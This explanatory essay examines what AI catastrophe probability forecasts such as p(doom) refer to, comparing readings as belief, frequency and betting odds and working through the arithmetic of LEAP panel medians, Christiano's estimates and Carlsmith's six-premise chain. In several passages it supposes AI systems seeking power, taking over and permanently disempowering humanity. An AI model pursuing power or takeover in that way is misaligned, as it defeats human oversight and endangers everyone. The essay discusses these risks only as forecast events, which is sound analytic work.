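# What probabilities in AI risk forecasts refer to

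## The numbers and the three ways to read them

An AI risk forecast is a probability that someone assigns to AI causing a catastrophe. Researchers state these figures in interviews and posts, survey teams collect them from hundreds or thousands of people, and recently AI models have produced them too. The figures differ widely, and the people who quote them do not always mean the same thing by "probability".

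On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, warned on X that AI might wipe out humanity. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he added, as reported in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* and many other outlets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two other forecasts. A few months before Hubinger's post, the median member of an expert panel put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. On 10 September, the median forecast of four leading AI models for nearly the same question was 6%.

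Some of these figures seem to conflict only because they refer to different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a group of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome could count as catastrophic in that study at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the result is compatible with the panel's 2%. Hubinger's figure does conflict with the panel's. If AI kills everyone within a decade, it has also caused a global catastrophe by 2050, so his event cannot be more probable than the panel's, yet the probability he gives is at least five times as high.

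Whether he contradicts the panel depends on what the numbers refer to. If he and the panellists are each reporting how confident they are, their numbers can differ and all of them may still be reporting accurately. If they are all estimating a single quantity in the world, at least one side is badly wrong.

### Who produces the figures

A person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is usually called their p(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. The exact event, date and conditions vary from speaker to speaker.

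The term P(doom) seems to have first appeared in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, whose members like to put probabilities on their beliefs. For more than a decade it remained half-joking shorthand among those readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to making such estimates at all, links this spread to an open letter that researchers signed that year. By October 2026 the term was "suddenly mainstream", as Harford put it in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

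Individual estimates cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. There is no standard method for producing these numbers, and some of the people who offer them say so. Hinton, whose range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

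In surveys and panels, many people answer the same written question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have published in the leading AI venues. Its 2023 round had 2,778 participants. The mean probability given for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4%, and the median was 5%.

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists the organisers chose for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and 80 were experts in fields that bear on existential risk. The forecasters estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They also spent months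 trying to change one another's minds, with little success.

The 2% comes from the institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere, along with forecasts from superforecasters and members of the public. The round that produced the figure ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that a global catastrophe in that round meant the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

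AI models have
 given forecasts as well as human panels. The 6% figure came from four models, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a mean answer of 10.2% from a larger set.

AI companies' safety documents differ from risk forecasts, though people often discuss the two together. Much of what the companies promise in these documents depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company commits to extra safeguards. A capability threshold contains no probability of harm. For example, a company can state what it will do once a model can help a novice build a weapon, but it need not estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

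### Belief, world and action

A probability can describe what somebody believes, how the world is, or the terms on which somebody would act. Suppose a woman in Oslo says on Monday evening that the probability of rain on Tuesday is 10%.

She may be reporting a **credence**, which is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a particular person has in a proposition given particular evidence. On this reading, the 10% describes her own confidence. She is as confident of a dry Tuesday as she would be of drawing a white ball from an urn with nine white balls and one black. Her neighbour, who has not looked at the forecast, may have a credence of 40% without contradicting her, because each number describes a different person's confidence. The theory of credence requires coherence, so if she gives rain 10%, she has to give no rain 90%. It does not by itself require her number to match anything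 about the weather.

Or she may mean a **frequency**, the share of cases in a defined group in which an event happens. For example, it might have rained on 10% of past September days in Oslo with a pressure chart like Monday's. The group is called the reference class, and the number depends on it. Among all September days, the share might be 40%. The Cosmos Institute's essay gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure.

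A single sentence can contain both kinds of percentage. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% and 51% are frequencies, shares of a countable group of researchers, while the 10% is a degree of belief.

Third, she could mean a **chance**, a probability that would belong to the world itself, whatever anyone believes. The standard example is a radioactive atom, which has an even chance of decaying within its half-life, and knowing more about the atom would not improve on that figure. Writers often treat chance and frequency as the same thing, "objective probability", as the Cosmos Institute's essay does, but they differ slightly. If someone mints a fair coin, tosses it once and melts it down, the frequency of heads is either 0 or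 1, but the chance of heads was arguably one half. Whether rain has a chance in this sense is debatable. If the laws governing the atmosphere are deterministic, Monday's weather already determines Tuesday's, so the chance of rain is 0 or 1 and the 10% measures only her uncertainty.

Finally, the number may be her **betting odds**, meaning the terms on which she would accept either side of a bet, or the probability implied by how she acts. At 10% she would risk 1 krone to win 9 if it rains, and would just as willingly risk 9 to win 1 if it stays dry. She has to be willing to take either side, because someone who takes only one may simply enjoy gambling. Most people never place the bet, so we have to infer their probabilities from how they act. Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother for her and getting soaked is 5. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has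 an expected bother of 5p, which is less than 1 only if p is below 20%. So if she leaves it at home and is acting sensibly, her probability is below 20%, but we can't tell how far below. Even to infer that much, we need to know how she feels about getting wet.

The number in a forecast can be read in terms of belief, the world or action. It makes sense to count frequency and chance as one reading, because both treat the number as a fact about the world.

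### Why nobody asks what the weather forecast means

For a coin toss, the readings all give the same number. In long runs, coins land heads about half the time, nearly everyone's credence in heads is one half, the chance of heads (if there is one) is one half, and a bet on heads at even odds is fair.

A meteorologist who forecasts a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different evenings can later count how often it rained. If it rained about ten times, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a rival says 20% for the same evenings, and each time pays 2 kroner for a ticket that returns 10 if it rains. Over the hundred days he spends 200 kroner and collects about 100. His forecasting record and his losses both give him reason to move his estimate towards the observed frequency. So a listener who hears "10%" need not ask whether it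 is a belief, a frequency or a betting price, because any of the three can be used in place of the others.

Tomorrow also happens only once. Rain counts as a repeatable event because everyone accepts grouping tomorrow with other days, and because more days keep coming.

All three readings are hard to apply to a catastrophe caused by AI. No past case obviously belongs to the same group, so any frequency depends on which cases one compares it with, such as new technologies that went wrong or species that met a more capable rival. There may be a chance of catastrophe, but no experiment measures it, and it would presumably shift with what governments and companies do next. Betting fails for extinction because anyone who bet on it could not collect. Harford makes a related point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasters accountable by having them name a measurable event and a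 deadline and then wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the event is the death of all humans.

The reading that most clearly still applies is credence, but without the two checks on the rival meteorologist. Two well-informed people can hold coherent credences of 2% and 20% for decades, and nothing need ever make them converge. The Cosmos Institute's essay concludes from this that every p(doom) is a subjective probability and that such a claim gives no information about the world. The first conclusion seems right for individual statements, and Grey and Segerie define the term in the same way. The second is too quick, because a belief can be worth hearing if the speaker has evidence that the listener lacks, even if no one can ever score it, though this doesn't settle how much the belief is worth.

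These readings are easy to confuse in print. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out "personally" and uses the word "chance". That is normal English and doesn't misquote him, but a reader could well take the figure for a measurement.

### A little arithmetic

Whatever a probability refers to, it obeys the same few rules.

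The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility sum to 1. LEAP's experts gave median probabilities of 4.2% for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 2% for one caused by AI. If one person had given both answers, that would leave 2.2% for a global catastrophe but no AI-caused one, and 95.8% for no global catastrophe. With medians the subtraction is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

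A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming that something else is true: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a p(doom) of 50% on the condition that someone creates artificial superintelligence. A reader might accept that figure, think there is a 40% probability that anyone creates superintelligence this century, and see no danger otherwise. Her unconditional probability for the century would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and she could truthfully state either number.

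Odds express a probability as the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Ten per cent is 0.1 / 0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. The panel's 2% is 1 to 49, and the AI models' 6% is roughly 1 to 16. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b). The conversion is useful near the ends of the scale, where large differences in odds look small as percentages. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9,999, differ about a hundredfold.

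The investor Marc Andreessen has claimed a p(doom) of 0. Probability theory permits that number, though the Cosmos Institute's essay calls it a logical impossibility. Someone who meant it literally would bet any sum against a cent that no catastrophe will come. Ordinary evidence couldn't change their mind either, because if P(A) is 0, then P(A and B) is 0 for every B, and so is P(A given B) for any B with a probability above 0. It seems more likely that "0%" is a way of telling people to stop worrying.

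Different readings fit different kinds of figure. Hubinger's "personally" marks a credence. The panel's 2% is the middle of many credences, and it is less clear whose belief that is, or whether it is anyone's. A superforecaster's number is accompanied by a frequency, the forecaster's past success rate, but that rate comes from other, shorter-term questions. A regulator who caps the acceptable risk of an accident may have a frequency in mind. A company that keeps building a technology that its own staff think has a 10% chance of killing everyone is acting on some odds, whether or not it states them.

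## Which event, by when, and on what condition

Only a proposition, a claim that will turn out true or false, can have a probability. "It will rain in Oslo on Tuesday" is close enough to one, because on Wednesday nearly everyone will agree whether it rained. "Doom" becomes a proposition only when the speaker specifies what would count as doom, what part AI must play in it, by what date it must happen, and what is assumed about everything else. Many well-known estimates leave at least one of these unspecified.

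Hubinger's forecast is more definite than most. He named an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline of ten years. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes him as calling the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. He did not say whether he was assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are.

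### One person, several numbers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a list of separate probabilities after seeing people misread a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. In his list, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "takeover" means that AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
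|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

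Lists of p(doom) estimates often put Christiano at 50%, close to the 46% in the bottom row. He gave 11% on the same day for the probability that AI takes over and most people die of it soon afterwards. He also warned readers not to take the digits seriously, saying that the numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. So the difference between 46% and 50% means nothing, but 11% and 46% differ because they are probabilities of different events.

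He held these views in 2023. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team and warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He added that most people could die. He gave an event and a rough deadline but no probability, so we can't tell how much his 22% estimate has changed.

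### "Really, really badly"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often quoted as giving a p(doom) of 25%. The figure comes from an interview at a Washington conference in September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

Amodei's two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves none for a mediocre future. Either "really, really badly" includes every outcome that isn't very good, or he was rounding and ignoring mediocre outcomes. Under either reading, 25% is not his probability of human extinction. He also gave no date.

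Later accounts of Amodei's 25% estimate added details that his wording left out. The Axios article itself explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which is careful about definitions in its own surveys, cited that article for a 25% chance of human extinction "within the next few decades". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the number to job losses and security risks in its headline and to "AI dooming us all" in its text. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) kept Amodei's wording but placed it directly after Hinton's estimate for extinction and Musk's for "the risk". Another Axios piece from the same day gave a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

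Amodei declined the term "p(doom)" and chose his own words, which are compatible with a probability of extinction of 20% or of 2%. Some people understandably wrote "extinction", because he was answering a question about p(doom), which many listeners take to mean the end of humanity.

### What has to happen

Human extinction is the clearest of the events usually forecast, and if it happens quickly it counts as both a global catastrophe and an existential one. Those two broader categories overlap only partly. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity within a year or two would meet LEAP's 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity then recovered. If AI systems took control permanently without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe on most definitions, but it would not meet a threshold based on deaths. No calculation can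 therefore convert LEAP's 2% for a global catastrophe into a p(doom), because the 2% includes disasters that humanity survives and excludes takeovers that kill no one.

"Disempowerment" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", meant it to cover any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If AI systems left humans the solar system and kept the rest of the reachable universe, some writers on LessWrong would count this as an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost nearly everything it might have had. Others reply that this isn't doom if people live comfortably around their own sun. Someone who expects that outcome could consistently put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 90% and of "doom" at 20%.

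The same people can give very different probabilities to two events with the same deadline. That 2% comes from the ninth wave of the LEAP panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave the smaller event 62%, compared with 2% for the global catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave it 70%.

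The 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks used an even looser definition of catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it covered civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as well as deaths and financial losses, so an event could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

### What makes it AI's doing

LEAP asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". That phrase is easy to apply if an AI system releases a pathogen, but harder if a general starts a nuclear war on the advice of a faulty AI system, or if two states go to war over who controls AI chips.

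Christiano thought it quite possible that AI speeds up technological change and that something else, such as a new weapon, then kills most people. He would not count those deaths as "from AI", although he doubted that the distinction would comfort anyone. A much wider definition would count any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It might include even a natural pandemic, if better use of AI would have stopped it.

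LEAP's experts also disagreed about which catastrophes count as AI-caused. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts with high shares wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those with low shares treated nuclear war and other familiar dangers as separate risks. Two people could expect the same futures, with the same wars and the same number of deaths, and still report different probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe because one of them counts more of those futures as AI-caused.

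### By when

A longer deadline can't lower the probability of an event. LEAP's median expert forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about 17 times the 2030 figure, so "the experts' estimate" is ambiguous without a date.

Forecasts can be put on a common scale by assuming that the risk is the same every year, though that assumption is questionable. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% for a decade, the assumption gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving each decade. The chance of surviving all 7.4 decades from late 2026 to the end of 2100 is then 0.9 to the power 7.4, or about 46%, so his forecast becomes about 54% by 2100.

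But Hubinger gives a reason to doubt the assumption, because his worry is the arrival of superintelligence. If that happens within the decade and goes well, the danger may be largely over, and his probability for the whole century might be barely above 10%. If he thinks superintelligence will probably take longer, most of the risk falls after his deadline. To convert a probability from one deadline to another, one has to know when the forecaster expects the dangerous period.

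Christiano's ten-year period starts when someone builds powerful AI. If that happened in 2045, a disaster in 2054 would fall within his period but after LEAP's 2050 deadline.

### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith fixed the event, the cause, the deadline and the conditions more carefully than almost anyone. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true:

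1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans, and understand how holding power would help them: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
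5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying as one goes down the list gives 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only because each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true. To estimate premise 5, the reader has to assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then ask how likely they are to go on to disempower everyone. A reader who forgets this assumption and estimates the chance of disempowerment from today's standpoint will probably give a much smaller number. Multiplying that number by the others counts the same doubts several times, so the product is too low.

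A single set of beliefs can support several different probabilities of catastrophe, depending on which premises are assumed. Carlsmith's probability was 5% overall, 8% if the systems in premise 1 become feasible, 10% if premise 2 also holds, and 25% if safe systems are also much harder to build than unsafe ones. Someone on a panel with Carlsmith who took the first three premises as obvious could announce 25% while Carlsmith announced 5%, even if they agreed about everything after premise 3.

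In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His update gives only the total, but modest changes to his premises would be enough to produce it. For example, moving the first five to 75%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50%, and leaving the last unchanged, gives 10.6%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports the later figure as his final estimate and adds that various reviewers used the same model and reached different probabilities. So sharing a list of premises doesn't produce agreement, but it helps show which premise people disagree about.

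Even this number covers only one route to disaster. It excludes people using AI to start wars or build weapons, so it is most naturally compared with Christiano's 22% for takeover rather than his 46%, which covers much more.

### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP's experts also forecast the AI-caused global catastrophe on two suppositions about how far AI gets by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Those who think a global catastrophe is only a danger if AI becomes very capable should give quite different answers to the two, and the median expert did:

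| By the end of | Slow progress | No scenario specified | Rapid progress | Implied weight on rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 37.5% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three, using the law of total probability. If progress must be either slow or rapid, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe given slow) × P(slow).

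If w is the probability of rapid progress for 2050, then 2 = 5w + 1(1 − w), so w is 25%. The same calculation gives 24% for 2030 and 37.5% for 2100.

These weights would be the same in every row if they came from one person with coherent beliefs. Both scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, so the probability of rapid progress can't depend on whether the deadline for a catastrophe is 2050 or 2100.

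Part of the trouble may be that neither scenario covers AI that is well beyond an assistant but can't match the best humans. The institute's account of the wave gives results only for slow and rapid progress, whereas an earlier LEAP wave had offered slow, moderate and rapid. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow. A reader objected, and the corrected account treats the 23% as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario, rather than the probability that it happens.

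If those shares were probabilities, with the remaining 49% on moderate progress, every row of the table would be consistent with a catastrophe risk under moderate progress of 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. These figures look plausible, since each lies between the figures for slow and rapid progress. So the table doesn't prove that the experts were incoherent.

Medians can also fail to fit together when every individual is perfectly coherent. Imagine three experts who all think rapid progress exactly as likely as slow:

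- Ana gives a catastrophe 0% if progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid, so 2% overall.
- Ben gives 2% and 20%, so 11% overall.
- Chloe, who thinks speed makes no difference, gives 10% and 10%, so 10% overall.

The median answers are 2% for slow progress (Ben's), 10% for rapid progress (Chloe's) and 10% overall (also Chloe's). The calculation above would imply from these medians that the group is certain of rapid progress, although all three people put it at 50%. The median answer to each question can come from a different person, but the law of total probability applies within one person's beliefs. The weights of 24%, 25% and 37.5% can therefore be used to check whether one person could hold all the median beliefs, but it would be a mistake to quote them as the panel's forecast of AI progress.

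### "If it happens" and "if we make it happen"

The institute summarized the scenario results as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. The experts estimated how likely a catastrophe is if progress turns out to be slow or rapid, not what would happen if somebody made it slow or rapid. The forecasts therefore don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, though a minister might reasonably read them that way.

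Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), uses an election to explain the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal claim. A forecaster in 2025 may well be right to say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue. But this forecast would give no reason to think that voting for Democrats harms the economy.

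An invented example shows how the risk of catastrophe could be higher given rapid AI progress even if speed had no effect on it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless about AI. Rapid progress has a 10% probability in a careful world and a 90% probability in a reckless one. The risk of catastrophe is 0.5% in the careful world and 5.5% in the reckless one, however fast AI improves. Someone who then learns that progress was rapid should think it 90% likely that the world is reckless, and so should put the risk at 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 5%. If progress was slow, the same calculation gives 1%. These figures match LEAP's medians for 2050. But a law that slowed progress in the reckless world would leave its risk at 5.5%.

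The experts probably had a causal effect of speed in mind, at least in part. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk. It is unknown how much of the fivefold difference would remain if progress were slowed deliberately.

Experts told Alexander that a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones. The forecaster adds as conditions everything that might affect both the supposed cause and the outcome, such as the state of the economy before the election, and checks whether the forecast still changes when only the winner differs. Ten yes-or-no variables require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, which is unreasonable to ask of a human but feasible with an AI model. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but of no study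 of how well it works. The choice of variables also matters. For example, holding fixed how much time society had to adapt removes from the comparison the main way in which rapid progress is supposed to do harm.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using *Freeciv*, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether forecasters can tell the two questions apart. Unlike history, a saved game can be replayed many times. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether Rome will lose its capital if it declares war. The researchers could replay the game from one save a thousand times, pick out the runs in which Rome declared war, and calculate the share in which it lost its capital. For the causal question, they would reload the same save, make Rome declare war while changing nothing else, and calculate the share again. If Rome tends to attack when it is already strong,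 the first share will be lower than the second.

Inside the game, each question has an answer in frequencies, so a forecaster can be clearly wrong about one and right about the other. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world, though this is more a hope than a finding. Even if he's right, the experiments would measure forecasters' skill and could not provide frequencies for the real world, which can't be replayed and gets only one attempt at building superintelligence.

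### Does the forecast include the response to it?

A warning about AI might change what people do about AI, whereas a rain forecast does not change the chance of rain. It is often unclear whether the person giving the warning has already accounted for people's response.

When readers asked Christiano, he said that his numbers took everything into account, including people's best efforts to prevent a takeover. He put the probability that human-built systems take over at 15%, or about 50% if people made no effort to prevent it. He wasn't sure what "no effort" would mean, though, since companies want their products to work and it's hard to separate ordinary caution from policy. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before any catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* explains that the study of 272 experts made the assumption about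 prevention explicit by asking twice, once for "business as usual", with no new measures aimed at AI risks, and once with "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

Publishing a forecast can change the risk it describes. Suppose the risk would be 12% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts measures that cut the risk by half a point. If an institute publishes 12%, the risk falls to 6%, half the forecast. Only a forecast of 8% would stay correct after publication, since 12 − 8/2 = 8. Critics could later point out correctly that the institute's 12% was too high, but it would still have been worth publishing because it halved the risk.

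A forecast can also help make itself true. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". If people give up when they hear a high number and keep working when they hear a low one, two different forecasts may each prove accurate if everyone believes them. Evidence about AI could not then settle which one to publish, because which one is accurate would depend on which one was published.

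This is a small worry for most speakers. One researcher's answer on a podcast barely changes what governments do, and the researcher can predict the world's response like anything else. The worry is harder to dismiss for Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, because a large part of what he has to predict is his own decisions.

### Is p(doom) hopelessly vague?

Some people who work on AI safety want to drop the term "p(doom)" altogether, partly because they consider it "hopelessly vague". Their complaint is that the ambiguity is easy to miss. Listeners can tell that "I'm worried about AI" is imprecise and may ask what the worry is, but "My p(doom) is 40%" sounds complete. Two people can therefore compare or argue about their numbers without noticing that one means extinction by 2035 and the other means any permanent loss of human control, ever. If a speaker doesn't say that their number assumes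 nobody acts, it can also make the outcome sound inevitable.

Defenders of p(doom) answer that ordinary speech is vague too, and that 50% is alarming on any definition of doom. Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast *Doom Debates* for a p(doom), concedes that the difference between 30% and 70% matters little. But he says that more than a third of his guests answer below 10% or above 90%, or object to the question, and that their views on policy often follow from these responses. For example, he says a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer to him once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%.

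The defence works for gaps of that size. Tegmark's number is at least 900 times Ball's, far more than even the 31-fold difference between LEAP's two kinds of AI disaster could explain. But the defence fails for most comparisons people make. Christiano alone gave figures of 11% and 46%, a fourfold difference. Amodei's 25% is only two and a half times Hubinger's 10%, so those figures alone are no reason to think Amodei is more worried.

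## Reading the numbers as degrees of belief

Two people who agree on the event, the deadline and the conditions may still give probabilities as far apart as 0.1% and 90%. On the subjective view of probability, these numbers are degrees of belief, so both people can be accurately reporting what they believe.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this view in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached it independently a few years later, and eventually summed it up as "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He meant that probabilities exist only in the minds of people who are uncertain. Both men's basic requirement was that a person's probabilities be coherent.

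### What coherence rules out

Coherent credences obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 10% to human extinction from AI by 2050 and 5% to human extinction from any cause by 2050 has incoherent credences, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI.

The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox instead derived the rules from assumptions about how reasonable degrees of belief behave. One was that a single number can represent how credible a claim is. Participants in the discussion at *Probability theory does not extend logic* identify this as the assumption that rival theories, which use a pair of numbers, reject.

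Coherence does little to narrow the range of estimates, since 0.1% and 90% can both be coherent answers. Nobody is fully coherent, either. The philosopher David Kinney points out that checking a large body of credences for consistency is computationally intractable.

Coherence limits how beliefs change over time. A coherent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Carlsmith discusses people who weren't worried about AI and then became much more worried when a model like GPT-4 came out. If they could have predicted that reaction, they should have been more worried beforehand.

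This limits how often a credence should swing back and forth. Someone at 20% should give themselves at most a two-thirds chance of later reaching 30%, since a higher chance would push the average of their possible future credences above 20%. By similar reasoning, a return from 30% to 20% is at most seven-eighths likely. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that ten such round trips should have at most a 0.5% probability. So when Christiano said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, he was presumably describing noise in his answers, since his evidence doesn't change that much from one day to the next.

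### What more to ask of a credence

A good credence should also respond to evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely if AI is safe as if it is heading for catastrophe. The person at 90% starts with odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. After three independent discoveries of this kind, that person is at 0.9%. The person who started at 0.1% is lower still, but the two now differ by less than one percentage point.

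This only works if the pessimist and the optimist expect different evidence. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay that accepts Bayesian theory, argues that they mostly don't. Another year without a disaster fits a theory on which AI kills everyone later about as well as a theory on which it never does. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and both people stay near their priors, the credences they started with. Some news might even widen their disagreement. If a new model finds many software flaws, for example, one side may become more worried and the other less.

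The essay contrasts this with asteroid risk. No human has seen an extinction-level impact, but everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics, and routine observations narrow the estimate whatever prior the observer starts with. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, similarly object that no theory lets anyone deduce the risk from AI.

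A commenter on the essay replied that people who argue about AI doom rely on claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that ordinary evidence bears on all of these. This seems to me to answer the strongest version of the argument, on which present evidence is useless. But a weaker version is enough to explain why the disagreement lasts. If both sides can adjust their theories to fit each new result, likelihood ratios stay close to 1 and priors matter for a long time.

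Forecasters therefore need to justify their priors. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2024) starts from the fact that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason for a low prior. But AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so counting past technologies can't determine the prior.

Ramsey also thought that credences should match frequencies. If someone believes that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, he wrote, the best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This is close to calibration, which tests a habit of judgement over many cases, so it can't be applied to a single forecast about AI.

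### Carlsmith and Ord on their own figures

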